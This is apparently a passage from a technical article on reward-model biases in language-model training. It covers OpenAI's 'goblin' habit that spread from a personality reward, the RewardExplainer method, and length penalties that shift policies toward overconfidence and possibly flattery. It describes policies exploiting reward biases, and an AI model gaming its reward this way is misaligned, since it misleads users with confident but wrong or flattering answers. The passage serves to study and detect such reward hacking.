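The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

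OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creatures became more common in those samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred during training and then fed on itself. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the policy wrote more of them. Developers reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model became more comfortable with the habit. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons,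 trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and fixing a reward doesn't change the data that earlier policies have already generated. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the Codex prompt.

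### The audit as a slice made after the fact

OpenAI's comparison is a slice, since it groups outputs by a stated property and compares scores within each task. One natural way to compute the uplift for a dataset $d$ with $N_d$ tasks is

$$U_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\big(\bar R_{i,\text{with}} - \bar R_{i,\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two terms are the average scores of outputs to task $i$ with and without a creature word. If the words had no influence on the score, the uplift would be positive in roughly half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. The percentage also says nothing about how large the uplift was.

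Nobody rewrote these outputs, so they may differ in more than one word. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in general, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To separate the effect of goblins from that of playfulness, the evaluator could replace "goblin" in "There's a little goblin in your config file" with "hiccup", which has the same number of letters and is about as informal. If the goblin version scores higher across many such pairs, the preference is for creatures rather than playfulness.

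A well-built slice could still have understated the problem. A single goblin is harmless, so a rubric that judges one answer at a time has little reason to penalise it. The harm comes from seeing goblins in answer after answer, and even a weak preference can cause that. In the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.1 points multiplies the odds of an answer by 2.7, though a bonus that small would seldom change which of two answers wins.

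Researchers can find some unlisted properties by counting words in a policy's answers to the same prompts before and after training, then building slices for the words that increased most. This wouldn't depend on someone happening to notice an unusual word, such as "goblin", but it would miss habits that have no characteristic vocabulary, such as restating the user's question.

### Proposing candidates from the scores

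*RewardExplainer* looks for such habits in the reward scores. It gives a language model, the explainer, two answers to the same prompt and tells it which one the reward model scored higher. The explainer proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. An editor then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The results also serve as training data, with the behaviours that passed as the preferred explanations.

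Testing both adding and removing the behaviour guards against an editor that improves every response it edits, as GPT-4o did when it corrected typos. Such an editor would raise the score even when removing the behaviour, so the candidate would fail. But if adding the behaviour also adds a useful fact, and removing it deletes one, the candidate passes because of the change in content.

On 300 new pairs, with three candidate explanations per pair, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' candidates passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o without this training scored 35% to 38%. Most plausible-sounding explanations therefore failed at least one test. Even these pass rates may overstate the explanations' quality, because a change of any size in the right direction counts, and random guesses would pass both tests 25% of the time if the tests were independent.

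*RewardExplainer* identified six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. It illustrates them with a question about a model whose accuracy was 68% and should be around 70% after an update, give or take 2 points. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Candidate bias | How the answer changes | Nearest property in the earlier slices |
|---|---|---|
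| Padding | Repeats the figure in a second sentence | Length |
| Polished wording | "Anticipate" replaces "expect" | None |
| Mirroring the user | Restates the earlier 68% first | None |
| Broader scope | Brings up precision and recall | None |
| Assertiveness | "Should" replaces "can" | Expressed confidence |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | Expressed confidence, but with a number |

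The last candidate shows why someone still has to sort the results by the rubric. Nothing in the question supports a figure of 80–90%, so adding it affects the answer's accuracy as well as its style. Mentioning the 2-point variation from the question would arguably improve the answer.

To test whether the candidate biases were useful, the researchers added them to rejected answers and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounted for about 2.5 points of the gain. For a newer Skywork model, it accounted for only 0.4 points. Because the training pairs had the biases added only to rejected answers, an evaluator should also check that the reward model hasn't learned to penalise them in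 good answers.

### A length penalty that changed more than length

When correcting a bias makes one property less rewarding, training can push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

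With $\lambda = 8$, every 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points. The twelve runs used four random seeds for each of three penalties. Each run lasted 600 steps of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with four answers to each prompt.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
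| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers that became wrong when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at its largest setting it also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions by 15 points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this drop. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. The 95% interval for accuracy with the largest penalty is wide (29% to 52%), but it lies just below the interval without a penalty (53% to 58%). The drop with the smaller penalty could be due to chance.

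The evidence that the policy learned to express more confidence is weaker than the evidence that it became less accurate. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 points of that 19-point increase came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because hedges use tokens and Fein and colleagues found that this same reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, so dropping a hedge would increase the reward in two ways. But a policy that had become less accurate without adjusting its confidence would produce similar figures.

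Many of the slices described earlier could not have detected any of this. When two answers have the same number of tokens, the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the margin unchanged. Length-matched slices for hedges, citations or factual errors would therefore have given identical results for all three rewards.

Agreement with the user didn't clearly change in these runs, but it could in others. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might favour flattery in some settings.

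A second experiment shows that a length correction can work across pooled answers and still fail in best-of-n selection. Lamparth and colleagues applied the length calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among answers to a single prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the calibration. On GSM8K's mathematics questions, all five scored longer answers higher, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

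### Why fixed answers can't show where a bias went

More slices of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can remove a bias for one starting policy but move it for another, even when its results on a fixed set of answers are identical in both cases. This holds for any score computed on those answers, even if the evaluator knows each answer's true quality.

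Their proof uses answers with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. In each starting policy the features follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, but their correlations differ. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's averages by

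$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation among the starting policy's own answers. If that policy's longer answers tend to be better, a reward for length also pulls quality up, and the correction removes that pull. With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four outcomes:

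| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence rises too |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | The bias moves and quality falls |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The correction removes something useful |

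The evaluation answers, their true quality, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any score computed from them alone is also the same.

The table has −0.5 in the first column where the published proof has +0.5. The published value makes confidence fall. Lamparth and colleagues use a rather broad definition of substitution that counts any change in another spurious feature, even a fall. Reversing the sign makes confidence rise and leaves the argument intact.

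The proof requires the evaluation answers to come from a different source than the starting policy. If they came from that policy and the evaluator knew $\beta$, the evaluator could estimate the trained policy's averages without any training by weighting each answer by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. It uses normal distributions only to simplify the calculation.

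This proof shows what can happen, but not how often. Under a second theorem, an evaluator can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring quality and all the other spurious features in the policies trained before and after the correction. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to report.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward or preference biases. In five, the policy's quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Another twelve found that the policy improved but didn't report enough about other properties to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the policy's quality at all. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers. Many of these corrections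 may work well, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

### How well benchmark scores predict a trained policy

Slice scores might predict an outcome well enough to be useful, even if they can't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues tested this for RM-BENCH with four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series. Each had trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset and had a matching policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another reinforcement learning method.

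In chat, policies whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy lost less of their score under style control. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-BENCH scores and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench.

The abstract calls RM-BENCH's correlation strong, which is too generous. The p-values match a calculation with 12 points, one for each of four reward models in three domains. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-BENCH and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so the data don't show that RM-BENCH predicts better. The points aren't independent, because each reward model supplies three. With four points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code.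 They explain that most code answers have a similar format, but a choice like this can raise a correlation if researchers make it after seeing the results.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a larger test from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each, and treated each of the other reward models in turn as the true standard. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Scoring more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

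These correlations are high enough to help eliminate poor reward models. They may overstate how well accuracy distinguishes between good ones, because label noise mostly adds random errors to a reward model's scores. Comparing two reward models with equal accuracy but different surface biases would be a harder test and closer to the choice developers face.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where, of four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. All four averages were within 1.2 points of each other and came from single runs, so this reversal could easily be noise.

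### Rebuilding the slices from the policy's answers

Since fixed answers can't settle the question, the evaluator has to look at what a policy does with the score. This procedure adapts Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations to the four-cell design:

1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.

2. Run best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run from each starting policy, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. Keep the prompts, the number of steps and $\beta$ the same.

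3. Compare the two sets of answers on length, stated confidence and agreement with users who are wrong. Add formatting, hedges and any words or habits that have become more common.

4. Measure correctness independently of the reward, with known answers, unit tests or people applying the rubric. A judge with the same instructions as the reward model may share its mistakes.

5. Build new slices from the optimised policy's answers. For the length-penalty runs, the evaluator would collect short, confident answers, some right and some wrong, and add either a hedge or neutral filler with the same number of tokens. The scores would show whether the reward model favours confidence in the kind of answer the policy now writes.

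6. If quality fell, repeat the run with a weaker correction, such as a quarter or half of the original. If a weaker version improves on the uncorrected reward, the first one was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something that carried information about quality.

The evaluator should also report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction. In training, halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less. Without these figures, a smaller drift in length could look like a successful correction when the correction has only shrunk the scores.

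Best-of-n takes less compute in step 2 because it needs no training, but it can only select answers that the starting policy already writes. A habit that grows over successive updates and rounds of fine-tuning, as the goblins did, may hardly appear among 16 or 64 samples. If a reward will be used to train a policy, steps 3 to 5 are worth repeating at several checkpoints during the run.
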